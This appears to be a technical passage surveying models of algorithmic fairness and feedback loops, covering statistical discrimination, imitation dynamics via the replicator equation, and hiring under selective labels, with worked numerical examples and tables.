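The gap depends on employers seeing who belongs to which group. Under a group-blind policy, both groups would have the same reason to invest and would invest at the same rate, but that rate could be the lower one. With groups of equal size, the pooled rate is 41%, which is above the cutoff, so employers accept everyone with an unclear score and group B rises to 50%. If group A were a fifth of the workforce, the pooled rate would be 36%, employers would reject everyone with an unclear score, and group A would fall to 32%.

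Coate and Loury consider a group-blind rule hard to enforce because a regulator would need to see everything an employer sees. Leaving the group out of a classifier's inputs may not be enough if the remaining inputs reveal it.

A well-meaning employer can do little alone to raise workers' investment. Workers invest before they know whom they will work for, so they respond to what employers usually do. Suppose one of 100 equally large employers starts to promote members of B with unclear scores. It loses an average of 0.14 units on each, because only 43% of them are qualified, and B's overall qualification rate rises from 32% to 32.2%. If 36 employers did this together, the rate would rise just above 38.5%, enough for the other 64 to profit from doing the same.

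A firm that makes up the whole market is in a different position. Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, model a firm that allows for workers' later response when it chooses its hiring policy. In the example above, accepting unclear scores from group B would halve such a firm's profit on the group for one round, from 0.13 to 0.065 units per worker, and then raise it to 0.31 in every later round. Somerstep and colleagues show that, with enough freedom in setting its policy, such a firm can bring two groups to the same qualification rate even if they start out with different skills. But it has to understand how workers respond to its policy. Coate and Loury point out that a single firm that attributes group B's low rate to innate ability could go on confirming its belief indefinitely, while one that understood the process would try other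 thresholds.

The model leaves open whether competition would weaken the stereotype, because all its employers hold the same beliefs and workers are matched to them at random. If beliefs differed and workers could choose where to apply, a firm with a better opinion of group B might gain an advantage by attracting the group's skilled members.

The two groups never compete in this model. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a survey of the economic literature, notes that group A would lose nothing if group B moved to the better equilibrium. This result depends on wages being fixed. In later models, where employers compete over pay, one group's wages depend on the other's, and a group may benefit from discrimination against the other.

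Separate groups also make the model easy to analyse, because one can study a single group and count its equilibria. According to *Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets* (2020), Coate and Loury's model has a discriminatory equilibrium if and only if it has more than one non-discriminatory equilibrium. Other models of self-confirming beliefs don't have this requirement. In *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination* (2022), an employer with limited attention can divide it unequally between two identical groups. The groups respond by investing differently, which makes the unequal attention worthwhile. There is generally only one equilibrium in which the employer treats the groups alike, so a modeller who checks one group at a time would miss the discriminatory equilibrium.

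### One retrained classifier for everyone

Machine-learning systems rarely work with one score and a separate threshold for each group. Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, extend the model to classifiers that use any number of features. (The first author, Lydia Liu, also led the lending study discussed earlier.) Each round, a new cohort decides whether to invest in view of the current classifier. The institution then retrains a single classifier to maximize its profit from all groups together. Group $g$'s qualification rate is

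$$s_g = H\big(w\,[\mathrm{TPR}_g - \mathrm{FPR}_g]\big),$$

where $\mathrm{TPR}_g$ and $\mathrm{FPR}_g$ are the classifier's acceptance rates for the group's qualified and unqualified members. The institution knows all these rates exactly, so the model leaves out selective labels.

The extension links accuracy to incentives. If a classifier is bad at telling qualified members of a group from unqualified ones, members of that group have little reason to become qualified. Fewer of them do, and the institution may then have less reason to fit its next classifier to them. This can happen even if the classifier doesn't know who belongs to which group.

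If some classifier is perfect for every group, retraining finds it, and all groups reach $H(w)$, the highest possible rate. The only other equilibrium has no investment. A near-perfect classifier is almost as good. For a single group that starts between 10% and 90% qualified, error rates of at most 1% lead to at least the rate that a perfect classifier would produce if the reward were a tenth smaller. This assumes that a mistaken acceptance loses the institution as much as a correct one gains it, and that costs are not too extreme.

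Problems arise when the groups need different classifiers. In one of Liu, Wilson and colleagues' examples, each person has a single score between 0 and 1. Members of group A are qualified if they score above 0.4, and members of group B if they score above 0.8. Within each group, scores are uniformly distributed on each side of the boundary. The groups are the same size, gain equals loss, costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and $w=0.6$.

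A common threshold of 0.4 is perfect for A but accepts half of the unqualified members of B, so 60% of A and 30% of B invest. A threshold of 0.8 is perfect for B but rejects two thirds of the qualified members of A, so 20% of A and 60% of B invest. Both outcomes are stable. At a threshold of about 0.57, 43% of each group would be qualified, but the slightest disturbance would move the threshold to 0.4 or 0.8. Only one of the two stable outcomes survives if the reward $w$ is below about 0.55 or above about 0.69.

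This example fails the exchange test. If both groups start at 45%, the institution chooses the lower threshold and A pulls ahead. If both start at 40%, it chooses the higher threshold and B pulls ahead. Equal groups separate immediately because the modeller has given them different boundaries.

The second example is more interesting for modellers who want to avoid assuming that one group is disadvantaged. Colleges may see letters that praise different traits in equally able men and women, so the two groups' applications differ but neither group's are weaker. To represent this, suppose the institution sees two features of each person, and that the plotted points are scattered evenly in all directions around a centre. In each group, a line through the centre perfectly separates qualified from unqualified people, but the two groups' lines are, say, 45 degrees apart. A classifier that uses A's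 line is perfect for A but misjudges a quarter of B's qualified members and a quarter of its unqualified ones. If costs are uniformly distributed and $w=0.8$, 80% of A and 40% of B then invest. Using B's line reverses these figures.

If the institution gains more from a qualified person than it loses on an unqualified one, its priority is to avoid missing qualified people. It therefore fits the classifier to whichever group has more of them, which keeps that group ahead. Groups that start exactly equal can remain at 60% each, but this equilibrium is unstable, and any real institution's data would contain enough noise to upset it. When the groups are the same size, the model passes the exchange test, even though their feature distributions differ. A group-blind classifier can thus preserve a gap between groups even when neither is harder to classify or has higher costs.

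The result reverses if the institution loses more from a mistaken acceptance than it gains from a correct one, as in the lending examples. The institution then fits the classifier to the group that is behind. That group overtakes the other in the next round, and the two keep swapping places indefinitely. This cycle depends heavily on the assumption that each round brings an entirely new cohort. If only a tenth of each group were new in each round, the same rules would keep both groups close to 60%, with a gap of about two points that changes sign each round.

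If the groups have the same score distributions, a common classifier gives them equal incentives, so any initial gap in qualification rates disappears after one round. Liu, Wilson and colleagues write that any hiring policy would then lead to equal qualification rates, but this isn't true if the institution may treat the groups differently, as the groups at 50% and 32% show.

| Classifier | Scores given qualification | Can groups with equal costs stay apart? |
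|---|---|---|
| One for everyone | Same in both groups | No |
| One for everyone | Different | Yes, unless one rule is perfect for both groups |
| One per group | Same or different, with errors | Yes, if a single group has several stable equilibria |
| One per group | Different, but perfect within each group | No, once people in both groups invest |

Separate classifiers would therefore close the gap in both examples with two boundaries. But if they don't classify perfectly within each group, they can bring back the problem of self-confirming beliefs. A group with a low rate may do better under a common classifier than under its own, because the other group's higher rate makes the common classifier more generous.

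It is hard to tell how often this matters in practice. Liu, Wilson and colleagues ran simulations with score distributions from about 300,000 American credit records, in which the scores of people who repaid and people who defaulted overlap heavily. With uniformly distributed costs, separate classifiers raised the final qualification rates of White and Asian borrowers and lowered those of Black and Hispanic borrowers, each by less than three percentage points. Much larger effects appeared only when they chose cost distributions with two peaks to give one group several stable equilibria. They prove that a suitable cost distribution can produce any number of stable equilibria, so the size of the gap depends heavily on costs that credit records don't contain. They also acknowledge that lending fits the theory awkwardly, because a capable business owner can still default after an economic shock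 that no investment would have prevented.

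## Modelling imitation within separate groups under a group-blind classifier

If groups have the same score distributions and face the same classifier, rational investment closes any gap in qualification rates after one round. Raab and Liu keep both conditions and still obtain a gap that never closes, because people in their model copy neighbours who seem successful rather than working out whether becoming qualified is worthwhile. People in a community with few qualified members therefore have few of them to copy.

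A group here is a community whose members copy only one another. The running example is a regional bank that offers the same loan in several isolated towns, where every resident applies.

### The bank's threshold

Town $g$ contains a share $\mu_g$ of the population and has a qualification rate $s_g$ strictly between 0% and 100%. The overall qualification rate is $\bar{s} = \sum_g \mu_g s_g$. In every town, qualified applicants' scores have distribution $f_1$ and unqualified applicants' scores have distribution $f_0$, and the ratio $f_1/f_0$ rises with the score. The bank ignores where applicants live and knows exactly how scores relate to repayment in the region as a whole, so the model leaves out selective labels and sampling error. Town sizes, score distributions and the bank's payoffs stay fixed.

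Let $V_{yd}$ be the bank's payoff from an applicant with qualification $y$ and decision $d$, where 1 stands for qualified or approved. Correct decisions pay more than mistakes. The most profitable policy approves everyone above a threshold $\theta$ that satisfies

$$\frac{f_1(\theta)}{f_0(\theta)} = \xi\,\frac{1-\bar{s}}{\bar{s}}, \qquad \xi = \frac{V_{00}-V_{01}}{V_{11}-V_{10}}.$$

This is called the Bayes-optimal threshold because no other rule based on the score earns more on average. It is Coate and Loury's promotion rule with the overall qualification rate $\bar{s}$ in place of the employer's belief about one group, so the threshold falls as $\bar{s}$ rises.

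### The replicator equation

Residents can see how well their neighbours do. Let $U_{yd}$ be the success of a resident with qualification $y$ and decision $d$. Approval makes a qualified resident more successful, and it also makes some difference to an unqualified one. The average success of qualified and unqualified residents is

$$W_1 = [1-F_1(\theta)]\,U_{11} + F_1(\theta)\,U_{10}, \qquad W_0 = [1-F_0(\theta)]\,U_{01} + F_0(\theta)\,U_{00},$$

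where $F_1(\theta)$ and $F_0(\theta)$ are again the chances of scoring below the threshold. Both averages are the same in every town, because the towns share the threshold and the score distributions. Each town then follows the replicator equation:

$$s_g[t+1] = s_g[t]\,\frac{W_1}{s_g[t]\,W_1 + (1-s_g[t])\,W_0}.$$

In each round, it is as if every resident copied a neighbour chosen with probability proportional to that neighbour's success. The denominator is the town's average success, so the share of qualified residents grows when they do better than average.

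The equation comes from biology, where success means the number of offspring. Weibull (1998), in *What Have We Learned from Evolutionary Game Theory So Far?*, explains how imitation can produce it too. Suppose people reconsider their behaviour from time to time, less often the better they are doing, and then copy a random member of their own population. If the rate of reconsidering is $a - bW_y$, unqualified people become qualified at the rate $s(1-s)(a-bW_0)$, since a share $1-s$ of people are unqualified and each copies a qualified person with probability $s$. Movement the other way has the rate $s(1-s)(a-bW_1)$. The difference is

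$$\frac{ds}{dt} = b\,s(1-s)(W_1-W_0),$$

which is the replicator equation in continuous time. Nobody has to know the bank's threshold or anyone's average success. The factor $s(1-s)$ is there because a change of behaviour needs both a person who changes and a person of the other kind to copy. A town without any qualified residents would therefore stay that way, which is why the model excludes 0% as a starting point.

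Other rules of imitation lead to the same equation. Schlag (1994), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, considers people who see only one other person's result in each round. He looks for rules that never lower expected payoffs, whatever the circumstances. The best of them is to copy someone who did better with a probability proportional to how much better they did. These derivations are approximations for large populations over limited periods, so a gap can last for ever in the equation but not in a finite town.

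### Why the gap never closes

Dividing each town's qualified share by its unqualified share cancels the denominator:

$$\frac{s_g[t+1]}{1-s_g[t+1]} = \frac{W_1}{W_0}\cdot\frac{s_g[t]}{1-s_g[t]}.$$

If $W_1$ and $W_0$ are positive, each round multiplies every town's odds of qualification by the same factor, so the ratio between two towns' odds never changes. For example, a town at 60% has odds of 1.5 and a town at 30% has odds of 0.43, so the ratio stays at 3.5. This holds for any common threshold, whether or not it is profitable and whether or not the bank retrains its classifier. In this model, a common threshold also satisfies equalized odds in every round, so the bank can meet that criterion indefinitely while the gap lasts.

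Raab and Liu's proof that gaps persist is longer, but their results follow easily from the conserved odds ratio. Equal towns would have an odds ratio of 1, so unequal towns can't become equal in any finite number of rounds. The towns are in equilibrium if every rate is 0% or 100%, or if $W_1=W_0$, so that copying favours neither kind of behaviour. The second condition fixes the threshold and therefore the overall rate $\bar{s}$, but not the individual towns' rates. With two towns, every pair of rates that gives this overall rate is an equilibrium, and these pairs form a straight line. With more towns, the equilibria form a flat surface. The starting odds ratios determine where on the line or surface the towns end up, and since those ratios aren't 1, the towns still differ there.

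The gap in percentage points can still change. An odds ratio of 3.5 can mean 60% versus 30%, or 99% versus about 97%. If the towns all approach 0% or all approach 100%, the gap in points vanishes, so the proof of a persistent gap covers only equilibria with $W_1=W_0$.

To test stability, suppose a small disturbance raises one town's rate and lowers the other's without changing the overall rate. The bank has no reason to move its threshold, $W_1$ still equals $W_0$, and both towns stay where the disturbance left them. No point on the line is stable in the strict sense, because nothing brings the towns back to it. But the line as a whole can attract them. If the disturbance changes the overall rate, each round changes the deviation by a fraction

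$$\lambda = \Big(\sum_g \mu_g s_g(1-s_g)\Big)\,\frac{1}{W}\,\frac{d\theta}{d\bar{s}}\,\frac{d(W_1-W_0)}{d\theta},$$

where $W$ is the common value of $W_1$ and $W_0$. The deviation dies out if $\lambda$ is between $-2$ and 0. Since the threshold falls as $\bar{s}$ rises, $\lambda$ is negative only if a stricter threshold makes qualification relatively more attractive. At most two overall rates satisfy $W_1=W_0$, and at most one of them can be stable.

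### A worked example

In Raab and Liu's main example, scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 1 for qualified residents and $-1$ for unqualified residents. The payoffs are as follows.

| | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Success of a qualified resident | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Success of an unqualified resident | 5.5 | 0.1 |
| Bank's payoff, qualified resident | 1.0 | −0.25 |
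| Bank's payoff, unqualified resident | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The paper offers a possible explanation for the odd-looking figure of 5.5. People may see unqualified neighbours get loans, invest in speculative assets and appear to prosper, and conclude that qualification is a waste of effort. With this payoff, being unqualified is the better choice only when the bank is lenient, which gives the model a single stable overall rate.

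The two kinds of resident are equally successful at a threshold of about 0.03. There the bank approves 83% of qualified residents and 15% of unqualified ones, and both kinds have an average success of 0.92. For these score distributions $f_1/f_0 = e^{2\theta}$, and the bank's payoffs give $\xi=0.8$, so the overall rate satisfies $1.06 = 0.8\,(1-\bar{s})/\bar{s}$, or $\bar{s} = 43\%$. Two towns of equal size that start at 60% and 30% then develop like this:

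| Round | Threshold | Overall rate | Town A | Town B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.01 | 45.0% | 60.0% | 30.0% | 30.0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 43.8% | 58.7% | 28.9% | 29.8 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 43.3% | 58.2% | 28.4% | 29.7 |
| Long run | 0.03 | 42.9% | 57.8% | 28.1% | 29.7 |

Near the equilibrium $\lambda$ is about $-0.57$, so each round removes more than half of the overall rate's remaining deviation. The gap hardly changes.

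The towns' relative sizes also affect where they end up, because the bank responds mainly to the larger town. If the town that starts at 60% has 90% of the population, it ends at 46% and the other at 19%. If that town has 10% of the population, it ends at 70% and the other at 40%. The odds ratio is 3.5 in both cases.

Another of the paper's parameter settings has a tipping point at an overall rate of 10%. The towns' overall rate settles at about 87% if it starts above that point and falls towards zero if it starts below. Towns starting at 60% and 30% would reach 93% and 80%. The gap would shrink from 30 percentage points to 13 while the odds ratio stayed the same, so the statement that a gap "persists" in this model is unclear without the gap's size and units.

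The overall qualification rate also depends on how people copy. At the 43% equilibrium, a qualified resident does better than an unqualified one in 85% of comparisons, because the bank turns down most unqualified residents. Average outcomes are equal only because a few unqualified borrowers do extremely well. If residents copied anyone who did better, qualification would spread until the bank approved half of the unqualified residents, which happens at an overall rate of about 86%. In continuous time the odds ratio would still stay constant, since people would still change only by meeting someone of the other kind in their own town. The persistence of the gap is therefore less sensitive to the copying rule than the overall rate is.

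*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) reuses the model to check a general limit on how far a classifier can drift from demographic parity as qualification rates change. The limit was close to the simulated drift when the groups' approval rates moved in opposite directions, but too high when they moved together. This check provides no evidence that real communities follow the replicator equation.

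### How much depends on copying and isolation

Suppose that residents' chances of becoming or staying qualified depended only on the bank's decision, as in Zhang and colleagues' model, and were the same in both towns. If $g_1$ is the chance that a qualified resident stays qualified and $g_0$ the chance that an unqualified one becomes qualified, then

$$s_A[t+1]-s_B[t+1] = (g_1-g_0)\,(s_A[t]-s_B[t]).$$

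The gap shrinks in every round unless $g_1$ and $g_0$ are at opposite extremes. In one of Raab and Liu's illustrations, qualified residents stay qualified with probability 0.8 after an approval and 0.1 after a rejection. Unqualified residents become qualified with probability 0.5 after an approval and 0.2 after a rejection. If the bank approves 80% of qualified and 10% of unqualified applicants, as in the first lending example, a 30-point gap falls to 13 points in one round. Copying prevents this because a resident's chance of becoming qualified also depends on how many neighbours are already qualified.

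Isolation is just as important. Raab and Liu call it their most tenuous assumption, and conjecture that even fairly weak exchange between groups would remove the gap in their main example. A small extension of the model supports them. Let 1% of the people whom residents copy come from the other town. At equilibrium, qualified and unqualified people are equally successful, so each town simply reproduces the mix of people its residents copy:

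$$s_A[t+1] = 0.99\,s_A[t] + 0.01\,s_B[t], \qquad s_B[t+1] = 0.99\,s_B[t] + 0.01\,s_A[t].$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that each round multiplies the gap by 0.98. The gap halves in $\ln 0.5/\ln 0.98 \approx 34$ rounds, and the 29.7-point gap falls below one point after 168 rounds. If the towns are equally large, the overall rate stays at 43% and the bank never changes its threshold.

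*Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) describes similar mixing in a different setting. People copy a member of their own group with probability $1-m$ and a random member of the whole population with probability $m$. If the two groups are the same size, half of those random choices fall within a person's own group, so $m=2\%$ corresponds to the 1% exchange above.

The conclusion doesn't depend on starting near the equilibrium. If there is any exchange in both directions, the towns must have equal rates at any equilibrium strictly between 0% and 100%. If $W_1$ were greater than $W_0$, the rate in the town that is behind would rise, because the people its residents copy are at least as qualified as the town. If $W_1$ were smaller, the rate in the town that is ahead would fall. So $W_1$ must equal $W_0$, in which case exchange draws the towns' rates together until they are equal.

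How much this matters in practice depends on the length of a round. If everyone reconsiders once a year, 1% exchange halves the gap in about a generation. If people reconsider once a decade, halving it takes more than three centuries, so a gap that is temporary in the model could still last longer than the lives of the people it affects.

Exchange narrows the gap much less when each community has its own stable equilibria. The two towns in the first example of a tipping point ended at 70% and 0%. With the same 1% exchange, they would settle at about 67% and 4%, so most of the gap would last indefinitely. Each town returns to its own equilibrium after a small push, whereas nothing in Raab and Liu's model restores the gap once it has begun to shrink.

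The gap would also close if some people chose their behaviour without imitating others. Weibull describes evolutionary models as combining selection with a source of variety, which in a market consists of experimentation, innovation and mistakes. The replicator equation contains only selection. If 1% of residents ignored their neighbours each round and chose between the two kinds of behaviour by tossing a coin, the gap would shrink by about 1% a round, even between towns with no contact.

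### Who belongs to a group

Raab and Liu define groups by who copies whom, because the result depends on isolation. They warn that race or sex may not mark meaningful divisions of this kind, and compare separating real groups to separating cultures, which usually overlap. Their standard examples are isolated communities and closed social circles. Men and women who live in the same households would hardly count as isolated groups, so the model is of little use for explaining gender gaps unless people mostly imitate their own sex.

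A gap between demographic groups can still arise indirectly. Suppose 80% of one ethnic group live in the town that settles at 58% and 20% live in the town that settles at 28%, while the proportions are reversed for a second ethnic group. If people copy their neighbours regardless of ethnicity, the groups' qualification rates are 52% and 34%. This 18-point gap lasts as long as the towns stay isolated and people don't move between them. A modeller who treated the ethnic groups, rather than the towns, as the isolated communities would reproduce the gap but misunderstand its cause, and would overlook the effect of people moving between towns.

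Policy may also change the boundaries. Raab and Liu leave open whether rules that treat demographic groups differently could lead members of different groups to start imitating one another. If so, group membership would be part of the state, and a model with fixed groups would miss that effect.

If people are still finding out what works, separation affects what they learn as well as preserving existing differences. *Social Learning with Endogenous Information and the Countervailing Effects of Homophily* (2026) studies two groups, such as castes or income groups, whose members learn from friends whether a risky action is worthwhile. Homophily, the tendency to associate with people like oneself, can stop a group from learning that the action is worthwhile, especially if people have few friends. But once both groups take the action often enough, homophily can make learning faster and more widespread.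 The two groups may have different costs, so the model is symmetric only if the modeller sets the costs equal.

Raab and Liu also choose to keep group sizes fixed, so in their model kinds of behaviour compete within each group. In *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025), the groups compete with each other instead, and under a classifier that never changes, even a minimal advantage can leave one group as the sole survivor.

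### Role models and effort

In an earlier model of imitation, people can imitate members of any group, but some role models are harder to follow. *On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies* (Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi, 2019) assumes that each person looks through a dataset for the individual most worth copying. The value of copying someone is the improvement in the algorithm's prediction minus the effort required. If no one is worth the effort, the person changes nothing.

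Effort depends on a person's own group. For a feature where more is better, such as hours of study, moving from $x$ to $x'$ takes

$$\max\{0,\; Q_s(x') - Q_s(x)\},$$

where $Q_s(x)$ is the share of group $s$ at or below $x$. The model averages this over all features and adds a minimum cost for making any change. Suppose five hours of study a week puts a student at the 70th percentile of one group and the 95th percentile of another. For a student in the middle of the group, reaching five hours takes 0.20 units of effort in the first group and 0.45 in the second. Heidari and colleagues attribute such differences to social and economic circumstances, not to inferiority. The formula is the same for both groups and depends on their present state, so it fits a symmetric model as long as the minimum cost and the weights on the features are also equal.

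In both models, behaviour is easier to follow when it is already common in one's group. But Heidari and colleagues' imitators find the best role model in the entire dataset, perhaps because the decision-maker has explained what they would need to change, while Raab and Liu's residents see only some of their neighbours.

Heidari and colleagues tested their model on records of 649 pupils at two Portuguese secondary schools. They trained a linear regression, a neural network and a decision tree to predict final grades in Portuguese, on a scale from 0 to 20, and let simulated pupils respond. They compared girls and boys before and after these responses by adapting measures of residential segregation, such as how tightly a group clusters, to use pupils' characteristics instead of addresses. Segregation rose in some cases and fell in others, depending on the algorithm.

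They then trained the linear regression with a fairness constraint. A weak constraint reduced clustering considerably, but a strong one raised it above its original level. Heidari and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects. Girls who receive a better prediction have less reason to change, but they also become role models for other girls. The first effect is close to Coate and Loury's worry about affirmative action. Which effect is stronger depends on the data.

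Despite the paper's title, the experiment can't show whether a gap lasts, because the pupils respond only once and nobody retrains the algorithm. It also treats a better prediction as an improvement in the pupil. The features include home internet access and being in a romantic relationship, and a pupil who copied a classmate on these might raise the predicted grade without learning any more Portuguese. In the terms used earlier, the simulation may contain a feature loop without an individual loop.

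A comparison of two regressions shows why effort is worth measuring. They had almost the same average error, about two grade points, and similar errors for girls and boys. Yet the difference between the sexes in what pupils could gain by copying someone, net of effort, was 0.04 under the first and 0.53 under the second. Heidari and colleagues point out that the second put only a quarter as much weight on study time, partly because it also used features that pupils can't change, such as their parents' education. However, they also penalised large weights far more in the second regression, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those features.

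Research on imitation has since moved closer to Raab and Liu's assumption that people have limited information. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) models people who see only some of the peers a classifier has accepted, and who imitate the one who offers the greatest net benefit. It treats imitation as a way to manipulate the classifier by changing how people appear, whereas imitation in Raab and Liu's model actually changes how likely residents are to repay.

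## Modelling a system that learns only about the people it selects

The bank in Raab and Liu's model knows exactly how scores relate to repayment. Real lenders and employers have to learn such relationships from selective labels, since they see outcomes only for the people they accept. A firm that hires few members of a group has little data on that group, so it judges the group's next applicants less accurately, which can lead it to hire even fewer. This can sustain a gap even if the groups have the same skills and applicants never change their behaviour.

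### Outcomes the decision-maker never sees

Selective labels can make a gap look smaller than it is. In the first lending example, 95% of group A's borrowers and 84% of group B's repaid. A bank that looked only at its borrowers would find a gap of 11 points, although the groups' qualification rates, 70% and 40%, are 30 points apart.

Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, for three common measures of fairness, equality among accepted people does not guarantee equality in the whole population. Equal opportunity requires qualified people in both groups to be approved at the same rate, which cannot be checked from the bank's repayment records because they include only people who received loans. The approval rate among qualified people in those records is 100% in both groups, whatever the bank does.

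The bank could fill in the missing outcomes with predictions. Of the applicants it rejected, 140 out of 410 in group A and 80 out of 620 in group B would have repaid. Suppose its model predicts 25% for both. The bank then puts the qualification rates at 66% and 48%, and the gap at 19 points. If $r_g$ is the share of group $g$ that the bank rejects and $\epsilon_g$ is the average overestimate among those people, Valdrighi and colleagues show that

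$$\text{estimated gap} = \text{true gap} + (r_A\,\epsilon_A - r_B\,\epsilon_B).$$

Here the model underestimates rejected members of A by 9 points and overestimates rejected members of B by 12, which removes 11 points from the gap. The bank can't observe either error directly because it never sees outcomes for the people it rejects.

A bank or employer needs enough records to make accurate estimates, even about the kind of people it accepts. The standard error of a statistical estimate is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, so an estimate from 100 records typically has ten times the error of one from 10,000.

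### A hiring model with two possible futures

Baek and Makhdoumi, in *The Feedback Loop of Statistical Discrimination*, build a model around this relationship. A group here is a demographic category, or another set of applicants such as the graduates of one college, that the firm learns to evaluate separately. New applicants arrive each round. In every group, skill $S$ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The firm sees only a noisy score,

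$$O = S + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma_t^2),$$

and knows the noise variance $\sigma_t^2$. Its best estimate of an applicant's skill is $O/(1+\sigma_t^2)$, which is closer to the average the noisier the score is. It hires everyone whose estimated skill is above a fixed level $\tau > 0$. The share of the group that it hires is therefore

$$q_t = 1 - \Phi\big(\tau\sqrt{1+\sigma_t^2}\big),$$

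where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Noise lowers this share because the firm wants people who are better than average, and a noisy score rarely provides enough evidence that someone is. This holds only when $\tau$ is positive. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) reports a corresponding result for a fixed number of places, where the group with noisier scores is underrepresented when fewer than half of the candidates get in. A firm that wanted only to avoid the worst applicants would hire more people from the noisier group. It would then collect more records about them, so the group could not get stuck.

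The number of people hired determines the next round's noise:

$$\sigma_{t+1}^2 = \frac{1}{(P\,q_t)^b},$$

where $P$ is the size of the group and $b$ is a positive exponent. With $b=1$, noise variance is inversely proportional to the number of hires, like the variance of a statistical estimate. Baek and Makhdoumi give two reasons for this link. The firm finds out how good its recruits are, and recruits later help to assess applicants with backgrounds like their own. Only the latest round counts, because employees leave and old observations become less relevant.

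By the main theorem, the firm eventually stops hiring from a group if $\tau$ is too high for the group's size. If $\tau$ is below that level, there are two stable states. In the active state the firm hires a constant positive share of the group, and in the inactive state it hires nobody. A group ends up in the active state if its noise starts below a tipping point, and in the inactive state if it starts above.

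The case $b=1$ shows why. Noise variance $x$ stays the same between rounds if $x\,q(x) = 1/P$. As $x$ increases from zero, $x\,q(x)$ rises to a single peak and then falls towards zero, because the hiring rate eventually shrinks faster than the noise grows. So $x\,q(x)$ equals $1/P$ at two noise levels, or at none if the group is too small.

### Two groups that start with 53 and 47 hires

Baek and Makhdoumi's illustration uses $P=12$, $\tau=1$ and $b=1$. If one unit of size stands for 100 people and a round is a year, each group has 1,200 applicants a year. A firm that could see skill perfectly would hire 15.9% of each group's applicants, or 190 people a year.

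At the active state, the noise variance is 1.24 and the firm hires 6.7% of the group, or 81 people a year. At the tipping point, the variance is 1.99 and the firm hires 50 people. Each round multiplies a small deviation from the active state by about 0.80, and a small deviation from the tipping point by about 1.23. Two groups that are identical except for their starting variances, 1.9 and 2.1, on either side of the tipping point, develop as follows.

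| Year | Noise, group A | Hires, group A | Noise, group B | Hires, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 53 | 2.10 | 47 |
| 5 | 1.78 | 57 | 2.39 | 39 |
| 10 | 1.59 | 65 | 7.17 | 3 |
| 20 | 1.30 | 77 | no limit | 0 |
| Long run | 1.24 | 81 | no limit | 0 |

Little changes for several years, and then group B disappears from the firm within about three years. In year 10, a group B applicant whose skill is two standard deviations above the average has about a 1% chance of a job, compared with 42% for an equally skilled applicant in group A's long-run state.

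The firm knows that both groups have the same distribution of skill and makes the best choice it can for the current year. In Coate and Loury's model, by contrast, employers correctly believe that one group is less qualified. The noise level is part of the state and the equations are the same for every group, so the model passes the exchange test when the groups are the same size.

### Why smaller groups do worse

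If the firm hires the same percentage of a larger group, it gets more records and can judge the next applicants better. Baek and Makhdoumi prove that a larger group has a higher hiring rate in the active state and can recover from a higher level of noise.

Doubling the group from 1,200 to 2,400 applicants a year raises the hiring rate in the active state from 6.7% to 12.4%, so twice as many applicants get almost four times as many jobs. The tipping point moves to a variance of 4.6, and recovery requires 22 hires a year instead of 50. The original 1,200 applicants are only just enough to sustain hiring. With fewer than about 1,170 a year, the group has no active state, and the firm stops hiring from it whatever the starting point.

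If the firm evaluated two halves of the larger group separately, the group's hiring rate would fall from 12.4% to 6.7% at best. The groups that started with 53 and 47 hires would both reach 12.4% if the firm combined their records and read everyone's scores the same way. Evaluating groups separately makes sense only if the same score, school grade or reference means something different for each group; otherwise, the separation itself causes the gap.

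### Variations and a simulation

Baek and Makhdoumi test several changes to the model, including one that lets applicants raise their skill through effort, which the firm can see. The cost of effort grows with its square, and if this cost is high enough, there are still two stable outcomes. Applicants make some effort in the active state, but their effort falls to zero as the noise grows without limit. Groups with the same natural ability then end up with different skills, as in Coate and Loury's model, although here the difference began with how well the firm could judge them.

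A longer memory changes less than one might expect. Suppose the next noise level is a weighted average of the level that the latest hires imply and the present one:

$$\sigma_{t+1}^2 = \alpha\,\frac{1}{(P\,q_t)^b} + (1-\alpha)\,\sigma_t^2, \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

Setting $\sigma_{t+1}^2=\sigma_t^2$ makes $\alpha$ cancel, so changing $\alpha$ changes the system's speed but doesn't move the active state or the tipping point. With $\alpha=0.1$, a small deviation from the tipping point grows by about 2% a round instead of 23%.

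Noise may also have an upper limit, for instance because the firm can apply some of what it learns about one group to another. Every group recovers if the limit is below the tipping point, but if it is above, a group can get stuck at the limit, where the firm still hires a few people. With a limit of 4 in the example, the firm would hire 1.3% of the group, or 15 people a year. A different formula for how the firm learns also gives at least two stable outcomes for some parameter values, and the firm hires some people from the group in all of them.

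So far, the firm could hire more of group B without hiring fewer of group A. In another version of the model, the firm has a fixed number of places and fills them with the applicants with the highest estimated skill. If the number of places is less than half the size of the smaller group, a group that starts with a low enough hiring rate disappears from the firm. If places are scarce enough, the smaller group disappears even when both groups start with the same hiring rate. With more places, two groups of equal size end up with equal shares if their initial hiring rates differ only slightly.

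When the number of applicants grows but the number of places doesn't, the group with the noisier scores gets a smaller share of the places. If two equally large groups have noise variances of 1 and 2, and the firm hires 6% of all applicants, about 65% of its recruits come from the first group. If the number of applicants in both groups then doubles while the number of places stays the same, that share rises to 71%, before any further learning.

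Baek and Makhdoumi also simulated a firm that trains a predictor instead of following their noise formula. In each of 100 rounds, 5,000 applicants from one group arrive with ten features each, and skill is a weighted sum of the features plus random variation. The firm estimates the weights by linear regression on the previous round's recruits. It starts with records of between 50 and 2,000 randomly chosen applicants. Baek and Makhdoumi set the hiring threshold so that a firm that knew the true weights would hire between 15% and 40% of applicants, and ran each combination of settings 300 times.

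When this target was 30%, every run ended with the firm hiring either nobody or between 20.0% and 25.1% of applicants (mean 22.4%). The second outcome was more likely when the firm had more initial records. Smaller groups again had lower hiring rates, and the smallest had no hires.

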